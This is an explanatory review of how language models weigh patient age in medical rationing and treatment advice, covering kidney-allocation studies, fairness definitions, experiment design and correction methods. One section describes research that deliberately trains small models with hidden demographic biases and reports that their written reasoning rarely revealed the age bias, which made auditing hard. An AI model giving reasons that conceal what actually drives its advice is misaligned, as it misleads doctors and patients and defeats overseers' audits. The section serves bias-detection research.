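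The preference for younger patients was stable. Hiding the earlier answers, shuffling the questions or swapping the order of the two patients changed the models' choices almost only when the patients had different numbers of children. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of age itself, because the descriptions did not say how long either patient would live with the new kidney. An 18-year-old would usually gain more years than a 55-year-old, so a model that chose only by years gained would give the same answers as one that gave older people's lives less weight.

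The models were also far more uniform than people. On average, people chose the less popular patient in a pair 17.3% of the time, while the models' rates ran from 0.2% to 6.2%. Each model's rate is measured against its own most common answer, so a low rate doesn't mean that the model agreed with most people. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate was only 6.2%, even though it usually chose the patient with fewer children, the reverse of what most people did.

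Newer models are similarly uniform in other medical dilemmas. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) put 50 cases to 25 physicians once and to 12 models ten times each. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet 11 of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The study did not isolate the effect of age.

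### Whether age or drinking came first

In a second experiment, Dickerson and colleagues used eight patients, one for each combination of age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (skin cancer in remission or no other major problems). They paired every patient with each of the others, which made 28 choices. They compared 30 rounds from each model with the choices of 289 people.

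They report each patient's win rate, the share of contests that the patient won. These rates also show how often a model preferred the younger patient. Each 30-year-old had four contests against 70-year-olds and three against other 30-year-olds, of which the 30-year-olds must win 1.5 each on average. If w is the average win rate of the four 30-year-olds, they won a share

p = (7w − 1.5) / 4

of their contests against 70-year-olds. For GPT-4o, w is 0.65, so p is about 76%. A model that ignored age would score 50%. One that always put age first would score 100%, and one that looked at drinking first and then age would score 75%.

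| Model | Contests between ages won by the 30-year-old | Win rate of healthy heavy drinker, 30 | Win rate of healthy light drinker, 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 68% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 72% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89% | 61% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 59% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81% | 53% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 43% | 68% |
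| GPT-4o | 76% | 57% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 49% | 72% |

People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but they sometimes chose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had also had cancer. The two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient almost regardless of other differences. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured light drinkers about as consistently. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the eight patients in the same order as people did.

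When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to making age their top priority. A doctor asking about a single pair of patients would be closer to this set-up, so the table may understate how much age would matter in practice.

A third experiment described some patients by the years of life they would gain instead of by age. The models gave more weight than people did to years gained and less to time on the waiting list. This weighting may explain part of the models' preference for younger patients, but the researchers did not vary age and years gained together.

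### Flipping a coin, and training on human choices

Someone who thinks two patients have an equal claim might want to toss a coin. When Dickerson and colleagues added this option to the 14 pairs, people used it across most of them, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though much less than people. Most models were no less decisive when the added option was instead "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

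Three of the same researchers later found nearly the opposite in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). They asked 12 models to choose between a patient with healthy habits and one whose drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have caused the illness. Most people gave the treatment to the patient with healthy habits, but the models mostly preferred to decide at random. Reasoning before answering made them, if anything, more likely to do so. These cases varied whether patients might be to blame for their illness, not their age, and the questions raised fairness directly, so the models might not choose at random between an 18-year-old and a 55-year-old.

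Dickerson and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a set of examples. They took 40 kidney choices from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on the first 30 and tested them on the last 10. Before fine-tuning, the models predicted 54% to 58% of the choices, little better than guessing. Afterwards, they predicted 69% to 77%. A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases with a few yes-or-no questions, reached 78%.

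When the training data included coin flips, the models learned to flip coins but did not learn when people would do so. Over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

Like training on doctors' notes, fine-tuning on people's choices risks teaching the model any tendency to undervalue older patients. The changes the researchers describe mainly concern drinking and children, so the effect on the preference for younger patients is unclear.

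### Other choices about whom to help

In *Inherent Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Ayoub, Balakrishnan and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a physician with very limited supplies who could save only one of eight patients. The patients were 16 or 75, Black or White, and male or female, and all were equally likely to survive the acute illness. GPT-4 saved one of the 16-year-olds in 87.8% of 1,000 answers, compared with 50% for a random choice. When the researchers also specified the physician's race, sex or politics, the share ranged from 77% to 89%. Race could outweigh age, since GPT-4 acting as a White physician saved a White 75-year-old in 17.5% of answers and a Black 16-year-old in 5.8%.

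Ayoub and colleagues argue that GPT-4 should have chosen all eight patients equally often. That is hard to dispute for race and sex, but for age they assume that only surviving the present illness matters. Yet a 16-year-old who survives can expect to live several times as long afterwards as a 75-year-old.

Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced on a milder kind of rationing, in which a doctor has one free appointment tomorrow and two patients who want it. Each model chose between the patients in 200 pairs. The patients also differed in illness, test results and medicines, so the effect of age cannot be separated from theirs. In one pair, Gemini Advanced chose a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease over a 43-year-old with breast cancer, explaining that the older patient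 was worse off. The other two models chose the patient with cancer because the disease was urgent. If Gemini's explanation is accurate, old age can count in a patient's favour when a model treats it as a sign of need.

The preference for younger people does not appear in every moral dilemma. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) asked models whom a self-driving car should spare, and all but one version of Llama seemed to ignore whether the people were young or old.

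*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) is the best test of a direct age effect in rationing. It gave GPT-5, a newer model, 30,618 choices between two patients on 8 October 2025. The scarce resources were services such as home monitoring, a fast appointment at a specialist clinic or a grant for rehabilitation equipment. The patients were 30, 60 or 90 and differed in seven other social details, but the instructions stated that their need, prognosis and expected benefit were identical.

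GPT-5 showed no significant preference between patients of 30 and 60. It chose a 90-year-old over an otherwise identical 60-year-old 41.1% of the time, 8.9 percentage points below an even split (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 10.5). The pull of age may be stronger than this suggests, because GPT-5 also tended to choose whichever patient came first, and did so in 76.6% of all comparisons. That habit often decided the matter before age could. Without it, the reported odds ratio of 0.23 would mean choosing the 90-year-old only

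0.23 / (1 + 0.23) ≈ 19% of the time.

Several other details mattered more than age. GPT-5 favoured Indigenous patients over White ones by 30.7 points and disfavoured major donors to the hospital by 18.0. It seems to have given priority to patients who looked disadvantaged, but not to the very old. Gandhi and Balas warn that the model had to choose one patient and could not propose drawing lots, which probably exaggerated all of these effects.

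### Arguments for and against counting age

One argument for favouring the younger patient is that they usually gain more years of life from a transplant. Americans aged 20 to 39 who joined the waiting list in the 1990s were projected to live an average of 31 years with a transplant and 14 without, a gain of 17 years. For those aged 60 to 74, the projections were 10 years and 6, a gain of 4. Critics reply that counting years also penalises people whose lives will be short for other reasons, such as disability or poverty, and that a person with four years to gain could lose everything they have left. But few critics would give an extra week of life the same weight as an extra 17 years, so the dispute is largely about how much the number of years should count.

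Under the "fair innings" argument, priority depends on how many years a patient has already lived. An 18-year-old should come before a 70-year-old even if both would gain the same number of years, because someone who dies at 18 has missed most of what the 70-year-old has already experienced. Svantesson and colleagues used a similar idea to defend age limits in intensive care. One objection is that years are a crude measure of how much a person has had from life, since a 60-year-old may have spent decades ill. Some versions of the argument treat a certain span, perhaps 70 years, as everyone's fair share. Under these versions, a 60-year-old would come before a 90-year-old, but there is no reason to prefer an 18-year-old to a 32-year-old, since neither has reached that span.

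The main argument against using age is that a person's life does not lose value with age, so if both patients would benefit, both should have the same chance. *I was afraid to go to the hospital*, a study of older people in Ethiopia during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that some guidelines and laws reject age as a direct criterion for rationing ventilators or organs. Defenders of age limits answer that age is unlike race or sex, because anyone who lives long enough will be both young and old. A rule that favours the young could therefore treat everyone alike over a lifetime. But this requires the rule to stay in force that long, and today's 75-year-olds may have gained nothing from it when they were 30.

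Age can also predict benefit poorly. *2024 transplant AI symposium* describes research by the transplant surgeon Dorry Segev's group, which found that older and sicker recipients still lived substantially longer with a transplant, even with a lower-quality organ. The obvious remedy is to predict each patient's benefit more accurately and to count age only as far as it improves the prediction. This would answer the objection to counting years gained, but it would not affect the fair innings argument, which depends on how many years someone has already lived, and age measures that exactly.

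The arguments recommend different choices once a case states the expected benefit:

| Choice | Most years gained | Fair innings | Equal chances | Models' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or 55, benefit not stated | 18 | 18 | Coin flip | 18 (eight models) |
| 30 or 60, equal benefit stated | Coin flip | 30, unless both are below the fair share | Coin flip | No clear preference (GPT-5) |
| 60 or 90, equal benefit stated | Coin flip | 60 | Coin flip | 60 (GPT-5) |

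GPT-5's choices are consistent with the view that a person has had a fair share of life by some age between 60 and 90. GPT-5 may instead have treated a 90-year-old as likely to benefit less than a 60-year-old, whatever the instructions stated. Asking it to estimate how long each patient would live could help distinguish between these explanations.

### How age counts in US kidney allocation

US rules give age a narrower role than the models did. According to UNOS's *Learn about EPTS*, every adult on the waiting list has an Estimated Post Transplant Survival (EPTS) score, which combines age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous organ transplant. A low score means a long expected survival. Adults with scores of 20% or less receive the first offers of the roughly one-fifth of kidneys expected to last longest, but the score does not affect how the rest are allocated.

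Within each group, patients are ranked mainly by how long they have waited, how well the kidney matches them and how hard they are to match, according to a guide from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees organ allocation. By the guide's account, people in their early to mid-50s can still have scores in the best 20%. HRSA updated the score's reference data in May 2025, so the score was still in use then.

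A separate rule gives patients under 18 priority for the 35% of kidneys likely to last longest, because a long wait can harm their growth and development, according to a patient brochure from the US hospital Erlanger (2019). That reason is based on medical need and does not depend on how many years a child has lived or stands to gain.

If the 18-year-old and the 32-year-old in the kidney experiment had no diabetes, no earlier transplant and little time on dialysis, both would probably have survival scores in the best 20%. Waiting time and matching would then decide between them, whereas the eight models chose the 18-year-old every time. A 30-year-old would normally come before a 70-year-old for the best 20% of kidneys, but a 70-year-old who had waited longer could come first for the rest. The survival score does not include whether a patient drinks or has children.

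McAdams DeMarco, Luo and colleagues (2017) found that the EPTS score was poor at predicting deaths after a transplant in older people (*EPTS Is a Poor Predictor of Post-KT Mortality for Older Recipients*).

### Why agreement with most people is not enough

Dickerson and colleagues treat agreement with human choices as a measure of how well a model reflects human values. By that measure, the models did well on the pairs that differed only in age. But the people saw the same brief descriptions as the models, and their choices don't show whether they were thinking of years gained, of fair innings or of older people as less important. The people in these studies also came mainly from Western, educated and relatively rich populations, so the majority choice might be different elsewhere.

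A model can also agree with the majority and still treat older patients worse than people would. If a different person decided each of 100 cases, at the average rate from the experiment, the less popular patient would receive about 17 of the kidneys. If Llama 3.3 decided them all and had the same favourites, that patient would receive fewer than one. Where most people favour the younger patient, the model would almost never choose the older one.

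Allocation rules do not simply follow popular opinion. Most people in the experiment favoured lighter drinkers, but the US survival score ignores drinking. A hospital that accepted the fair innings argument could publish a rule based on it, explain the rule and let patients challenge it. Gandhi and Balas object mainly that a model applies such a preference without disclosing it, so nobody can approve or reject it.

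## How to tell ageism from sound use of age

Researchers who test models for racial bias usually apply a simple rule: the answer must not change when only the patient's race does. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, use a formal version called counterfactual fairness. In slightly simplified notation, it requires that

P(y | x, a) = P(y | x, a′) for every possible answer y,

where x is everything else in the vignette, and a and a′ are two values of the protected trait, such as Black and White.

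To apply this rule, Xiao and colleagues kept 801 of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The questions they dropped included those in which a sensitive trait might affect the correct diagnosis. The same filter would ruin a test for ageism because it would remove the questions about breast screening, drug doses and vague abdominal pain, where age matters to the answer and prejudice is hardest to spot.

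A model can also follow the rule and still give bad advice, for example by recommending the same starting dose of opioids for dying patients aged 30 and 90. It may be right to break the rule by sending an 85-year-old with abdominal pain to a doctor sooner than a younger adult.

Part of the problem is that x omits details that change with age. Counterfactual fairness comes from the study of cause and effect, but swapping a word in a prompt tests only whether the model reacts to that word, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out. If a real woman aged from 60 to 85, her kidney function, muscle mass and life expectancy would change too. A vignette that gives only her age and diagnosis leaves the model to infer the rest, and reasonable inferences differ between 60 and 85.

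### Routes from age to advice

The table lists the main ways age can change a model's advice. The first four are legitimate in principle, and the last two are ageist.

| Route | Example | What a vignette can state to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment risk | Older kidneys clear a drug more slowly | Kidney function, other illnesses, estimated surgical risk |
| Life expectancy | The patient may not live through the time to benefit | Expected survival with and without treatment |
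| Unstated frailty | The model guesses that an 85-year-old is frail | Walking, daily tasks, recent falls |
| The patient's wishes | The model guesses that the patient prefers comfort to a longer life | What the patient wants |
| Stereotype | The model treats a clear-thinking patient as confused | Nothing, because the facts already contradict it |
| Lower worth of an older life | The model counts an extra year as less valuable at 85 | Nothing |

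Wishes justify different advice only if they are the patient's own. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which relatives and chosen representatives wrongly predicted patients' treatment preferences in a third of cases. A model that knows only the patient's age is unlikely to do better. Preferences also change. In another study the paper cites, more than a third of outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease changed their minds about resuscitation or ventilation within a year. If a vignette does not state the patient's wishes, the model should ask about them, whatever the patient's age.

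### The direct age effect in numbers

Take an invented example. A model recommends an operation to 90% of fit patients and 40% of frail ones, whatever their age. In the population, 20% of 60-year-olds and 50% of 85-year-olds are frail. If the vignette does not mention frailty and the model guesses in line with these figures, it recommends the operation in

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of answers at 60, and

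0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% of answers at 85.

The age gap is 15 points, although the model treats equally fit patients the same. The gap should vanish once the vignette states how fit the patient is. Anything that remains is the direct age effect, which for patients in a given state of health h, with the same wishes, is

D(h) = P(operation | 60, h) − P(operation | 85, h).

Suppose a second model gives 60-year-olds the same advice but recommends the operation to only 80% of fit and 30% of frail 85-year-olds. When frailty is unstated, it recommends the operation to 55% of 85-year-olds, an age gap of 25 points. Stating frailty would remove 15 of those points and leave a direct age effect of 10 points.

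Researchers should report D separately for fit and frail patients. A model could give frail patients the same advice at both ages but recommend less treatment for fit 85-year-olds, who have the most to lose if someone wrongly assumes they are frail. An average over both groups would understate that effect.

A model can still be ageist even if stating frailty removes the whole gap. Suppose a third model uses the original rates, 90% and 40%, but overestimates the share of 85-year-olds who are frail, at 80% instead of the true 50%. It would recommend the operation in only 50% of answers at 85, 30 points below its rate at 60. Stating frailty would remove this gap, yet half of it came from the overestimate. The same error would affect real patients whenever their notes left frailty out. Researchers could detect it by asking the model, in a separate prompt, how likely the patient is to be frail,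 and comparing the answer with survey data.

### What age predicts once frailty is known

A direct age effect would clearly be unsound if doctors learned nothing more from a patient's age once they knew how frail the patient was. But age might still help predict how well the patient will do. Studies of intensive care offer some evidence on this, because many of them recorded both age and frailty.

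Frailty matters independently of age. *The Clinical Frailty Scale for mortality prediction* pooled data on 23,989 patients whom doctors had rated on a scale from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). Among patients aged 65 and over, the death rate in intensive care was 34% higher for those rated 5 or above than for the rest, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness (95% confidence interval 25% to 44%). In *Impact of frailty on long-term mortality in older patients receiving intensive care*, 6.2% of the fittest patients and 42.9% of the frailest died within six months.

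PulmCCM's *New Guideline on ICU Care for Older Adults*, a commentary for intensive care doctors, describes the link between age and death as inconsistent in reviews that account for frailty and other illnesses. It gives the example of a 45-year-old heavy drinker with cirrhosis and kidney failure, who may be less likely to survive an emergency operation than an 85-year-old marathon runner.

In *Management and outcomes in critically ill nonagenarian versus octogenarian patients*, Bruno, Wernly and colleagues compared 790 patients aged 90 and over with 7,110 in their eighties. Within 30 days, 45% of the older group and 40% of the younger group had died. After adjusting for frailty, sex and severity of illness, they found no significant difference in mortality and concluded that being 90 or older was "no particular risk factor".

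That conclusion is too strong. The adjusted odds of death were 1.25 times as high in the older group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.74. If 40% of patients in their eighties die, this range is compatible with a death rate from about 38% to 54% among similar patients in their nineties. It is also unclear whether the researchers adjusted for age. A note to their results lists it among the adjustments, but the description of their methods does not. If they did adjust for it, the 1.25 measures only a jump in the odds at 90, on top of any gradual rise with age.

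Another analysis of the same two multinational studies makes that more plausible. *Contribution of information about acute and geriatric characteristics to decisions* (Beil, van Heerden and colleagues, 2023) examined when doctors limited life-sustaining treatment for patients aged 80 and over. After adjustment for frailty, sex and severity of illness, each additional year of age raised the odds that doctors withheld treatment by 4% in one study and 6% in the other, or by 48% and 79% over ten years. Bruno and colleagues, however, found no difference in withholding between the two age groups after adjustment (odds ratio 0.95). The results would be easier to reconcile if Bruno and colleagues' adjustment had already removed the gradual effect of age.

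Other studies suggest that age adds information about a patient's risk of death. In *A prospective multicenter cohort study of frailty in younger critically ill patients*, 36% of frail patients under 65 died, compared with 59% of those aged 65 and over, but this comparison did not adjust for differences in illness. Sviri and colleagues describe a study of eleven European intensive care units in which death rates still rose with age after the researchers controlled for long-term and acute disease.

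Some of this apparent effect of age could be frailty that the scales did not measure. *The FRAIL scale independently predicts 28-day mortality in critically ill older adults* (2026) compared two frailty scales in the same patients. Both were associated with death, but only one still predicted it in the main adjusted analysis. If doctors' scales are imperfect, a model also has some reason to use age to estimate frailty when a vignette describes the patient only as "mildly frail".

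A small direct age effect therefore does not prove ageism. But a higher risk of death does not necessarily mean a smaller benefit from treatment. In the European study, the difference in death rates between the patients whom doctors admitted and those they refused was greatest among people over 65. This does not prove that admission saved lives, because the two groups differed in more than treatment. Still, the patient with the worse outlook may gain more. To use invented figures, if a treatment cut the risk of death from 20% to 15% at age 60 and from 50% to 40% at 85, it would save twice as many lives among the older patients.

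Past treatment also affects the data. Doctors in the two multinational studies limited life-sustaining treatment for 40% of patients aged 90 and over and 33% of those in their eighties. If some of those decisions shortened lives, they raised the death rate among the oldest patients, and a model trained on the records could wrongly treat that higher rate as a reason to limit treatment.

A better fairness condition for age would hold the expected benefit fixed:

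P(y | b, w, a) = P(y | b, w, a′),

where b stands for the benefits and harms the patient can expect from each option, w for the patient's wishes, and a and a′ for two ages. A model may use age to estimate b, but two patients with the same b and w should get the same advice. Nobody can observe b directly, so researchers need outcome data or expert judgment to estimate it.

### A better experiment

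To apply this condition, researchers should vary age and frailty independently. For the operation, they might use ages from 45 to 95 in steps of five, three levels of frailty and two sets of wishes (to live as long as possible, or above all to avoid long stays in hospital). That makes 11 × 3 × 2 = 66 versions of each case. Adding every age from 77 to 82 would show whether the advice changes abruptly at 80, as some doctors' decisions do.

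The vignettes should give facts about the patient's health, not conclusions. In a pilot for their pain study, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating and asked four models to assess the pain. The models repeated the patient's rating in 61% to 100% of answers, which made a bias hard to detect. Calling an 85-year-old "an excellent candidate for surgery" could have the same effect. It would be better to write that she climbs two flights of stairs without stopping and has normal kidney function.

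Researchers should also express age in more than one way. When Young and Matthews used names to suggest race and sex, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Most of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for White men. If the researchers had used only one name per group, they might have mistaken the effect of one name for a racial difference. An age study could use "85-year-old" in some versions and a date of birth in others, and include patients aged 84 and 86.

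Researchers should measure the noise floor at each age. It is tempting to measure it only for the reference patient, but Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this can mislead. If the reference patient receives the operation in a share p of answers, and the other patient's rate is higher by δ, then

flip rate − noise floor of the reference patient = δ(1 − 2p).

If the 85-year-old in the invented example is the reference, p is 0.65 and δ is 0.15. Two answers about this patient disagree 45.5% of the time by chance, while an answer about the 85-year-old and one about the 60-year-old disagree only 41% of the time. A researcher who compared these two figures might therefore miss a real gap of 15 points between the ages.

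Asking the same question five times and taking the majority answer lowered the noise floor by 39% in the main model that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). This makes an effect easier to detect, but a patient or doctor usually sees only one answer, so researchers should also report single-answer rates.

Young and Matthews also calculate the smallest difference that each comparison could reliably detect:

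smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and n is the number of pairs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If a model recommends the operation to about 80% of 60-year-olds and 70% of 85-year-olds with the same health, s is about 0.61, and detecting the 10-point difference takes about 290 pairs. Ideally, each pair would come from a different case. With the six cases in part of the pain study, the lowest p-value that a case-by-case test could produce was 2/64, or 0.031. No result that weak could pass a correction for seven comparisons.

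Patients' actual outcomes can serve as the outside standard for deciding which answer is better. Young and Matthews describe an emergency triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues that judged changes in priority by what happened to the patients. Age was among the details that led to harmful changes, along with homelessness and a psychiatric history, while race, language and insurance were not. This suggests that models can use age in ways that hurt patients, but Young and Matthews do not say which ages were affected or whether the patients moved up or down the queue.

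A panel of clinicians is the other option, though graders can disagree as much as the palliative care doctors did. The testing software from Bellibatlu and colleagues lets a clinician mark a range of acceptable actions for each case in advance, but their study did not use this feature to measure bias. In an age study, the panel would set a range for every combination of age and frailty. If changing the age changed the advice but kept it within the range, age would have decided between reasonable options. New advice outside the range would be a clinical error.

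### Models trained to favour the young

Reading a model's reasoning would be the easiest way to learn why it gave different advice. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested how well this works by training models to be biased. Because they knew which bias they had planted, they could check whether an investigator found it.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on exam-style questions about treatment. They taught it to choose the most aggressive option for patients aged 19, 23 or 28, whether or not the case called for it, and the correct option for older patients. They created other models that tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women or to choose low doses for Asian patients.

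Before training, Llama chose the aggressive option for 30% of the young patients and 23% of the others. The researchers kept only the trained versions that chose it for at least 60% of the young patients and at most 30% of the others, which left 43 models with the age bias. They then had another model, Gemma 4 31B, investigate each one. They gave Gemma ten of the model's answers and let it question the model and write new cases, but did not tell it whether the model was biased. A third model scored Gemma's conclusions from 1 to 5.

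The age bias was the hardest of the three to identify and the race bias the easiest. The models' written reasoning helps explain why:

| Planted bias | Models | Biased answers whose reasoning used the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Low doses for Asian patients | 61 | 79% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis in women | 59 | 44% |
| Aggressive treatment of the young | 43 | 9% |

Models that mentioned the trait more often were much easier to audit (rank correlation 0.79). About nine in ten answers with the age bias would have given a doctor an argument for stronger treatment that did not rely on the patient's age.

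The 9% figure might be higher for a bias that arose naturally. Wang and colleagues trained the models to answer without reasoning and asked them to reason only during testing. A model that learned from medical notes to treat older patients differently might also learn the reasons doctors gave. Age may also be easy to overlook because exam questions routinely mention it but rarely mention race.

The researchers also gave the auditor three tools for examining or changing the models' internal activity, and all three helped it find the race bias. One tool, honesty steering, pushes a model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honest statements. It lowered the auditor's average score on the age-biased models by 0.21 points. In one case, the steered model wrongly stated that a patient was taking lithium. The auditor then pursued a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium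 and never tested age, and its score for that model fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

Comparing answers for young and older patients would probably have worked better. The planted gap was at least 30 percentage points, which 50 answers for each group would usually be enough to detect. The auditor could have run this test, but when it had neither steering nor the other tools, it used an average of only about 4 of its 15 turns on the age-biased models. It also had to work out which trait to test, which a researcher studying ageism already knows.

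The age gap in these models came mainly from overtreatment of the young, although it could easily pass for undertreatment of the old.

### Telling a model to ignore a trait

The easiest correction is an instruction in the prompt. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) tested one on six models in November and December 2025. They wrote two epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment, each with a version about a well-off man and another about a poor woman with the same symptoms. In half the tests, they added a sentence asking the model to consider the case after removing all irrelevant facts.

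The table shows how many percentage points more often each model was right about the man. A negative number means it was right more often about the woman.

| Model | Diagnosis, original | Diagnosis, with instruction | Treatment, original | Treatment, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 | 0 | 70 | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
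| Grok 4.1 | 60 | −10 | −20 | 30 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 45 | 27 | 25 | 8 |

The instruction helped on average, and it removed both gaps in GPT-5.2. But the diagnosis gap grew in three models. Each rate comes from only ten answers, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

A model can also show a small gap while giving bad advice. Claude Opus 4.5 had no diagnosis gap at first because it was wrong about both patients every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's treatment gap shrank partly because its accuracy for the man fell from 100% to 70%.

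Bhansali and colleagues did not vary age, and their instruction would be hard to apply to it because it leaves the model to decide which facts are irrelevant, and a model could misjudge when age matters. Aljohani and colleagues used a more specific triage prompt, which told models to rely only on clinical severity and ignore race, language, insurance and housing. Adding age to that list could make a model miss the extra danger of vague abdominal pain at 85. A more suitable prompt might tell the model to use age only to estimate risks and benefits, to prefer stated facts about the patient's health, and to ask what the patient wants. None of these studies tested such a prompt.

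### Training for equal answers

Developers can also change the model itself. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, proposed a way to do this for race and gender. A teacher model answers a medical question that contains no demographic details. The researchers then add a race and gender to the question, and the model being trained answers it twice. A program marks the answer closer in meaning to the teacher's as the better one, and the researchers train the model to prefer such answers. They report that this significantly reduced the biases they had measured.

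Poulain and colleagues warn that the method suits only questions where no difference between groups is justified. The teacher's answer would be a poor target for age, because the teacher might answer a question that gives no age as if the patient were a middle-aged adult. Training would then reward the model for giving an 85-year-old the same advice.

The invented example shows what could go wrong. Suppose that a developer makes the model recommend the operation to 80% of patients at both 60 and 85, while still recommending it to 90% of fit patients. Half of the 85-year-olds are frail, so the model would have to recommend the operation to 70% of them:

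0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%.

The model recommends the operation to only 40% of frail patients at age 60. The correction would remove a 15-point age gap that came entirely from frailty, but it would create a direct age effect of 30 points among frail patients. It would also expose more of the weakest older patients to surgery.

Another approach removes information about age from the model's internal activity. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that interpret medical images. During training, a small classifier is trained to predict the patient's age, sex and race from that activity, h, and the researchers adjust the model to make the prediction harder. This reduces the mutual information I(a; h), which is zero when h contains no information about the trait a.

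Bhosale and colleagues report smaller differences between groups in the quality of chest X-ray reports and of answers about skin lesions. They also found a trade-off between reducing those differences and overall performance. Since a model that is equally bad for everyone has no gap, they use a score that rewards both:

score = average performance / (1 + gap between groups).

Removing age completely would be riskier for a model that gives treatment advice, because frailty and age are linked. In the invented example, with equal numbers of patients aged 60 and 85, 71% of the frail patients are 85, compared with 38% of the fit ones. Anything inside the model that distinguished frail patients from fit ones would therefore also reveal something about their age, so a developer who removed every trace of age would also remove the model's ability to tell frail patients from fit ones.

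A safer correction would target only the direct effect of age. Developers could train a model on pairs of patients aged 60 and 85 with the same health, prognosis and wishes, and reward it for giving both the same advice. They would also include pairs whose frailty or kidney function differed, for whom the advice should differ. Wang and colleagues introduced each bias using about 2,000 invented questions, and found that including patients without the trait helped to confine the bias to the intended group. A similar number of well-chosen pairs might reduce an age bias in a small model, but developers would then have to check that the model still recommended a lower starting dose of opioids for a 90-year-old.
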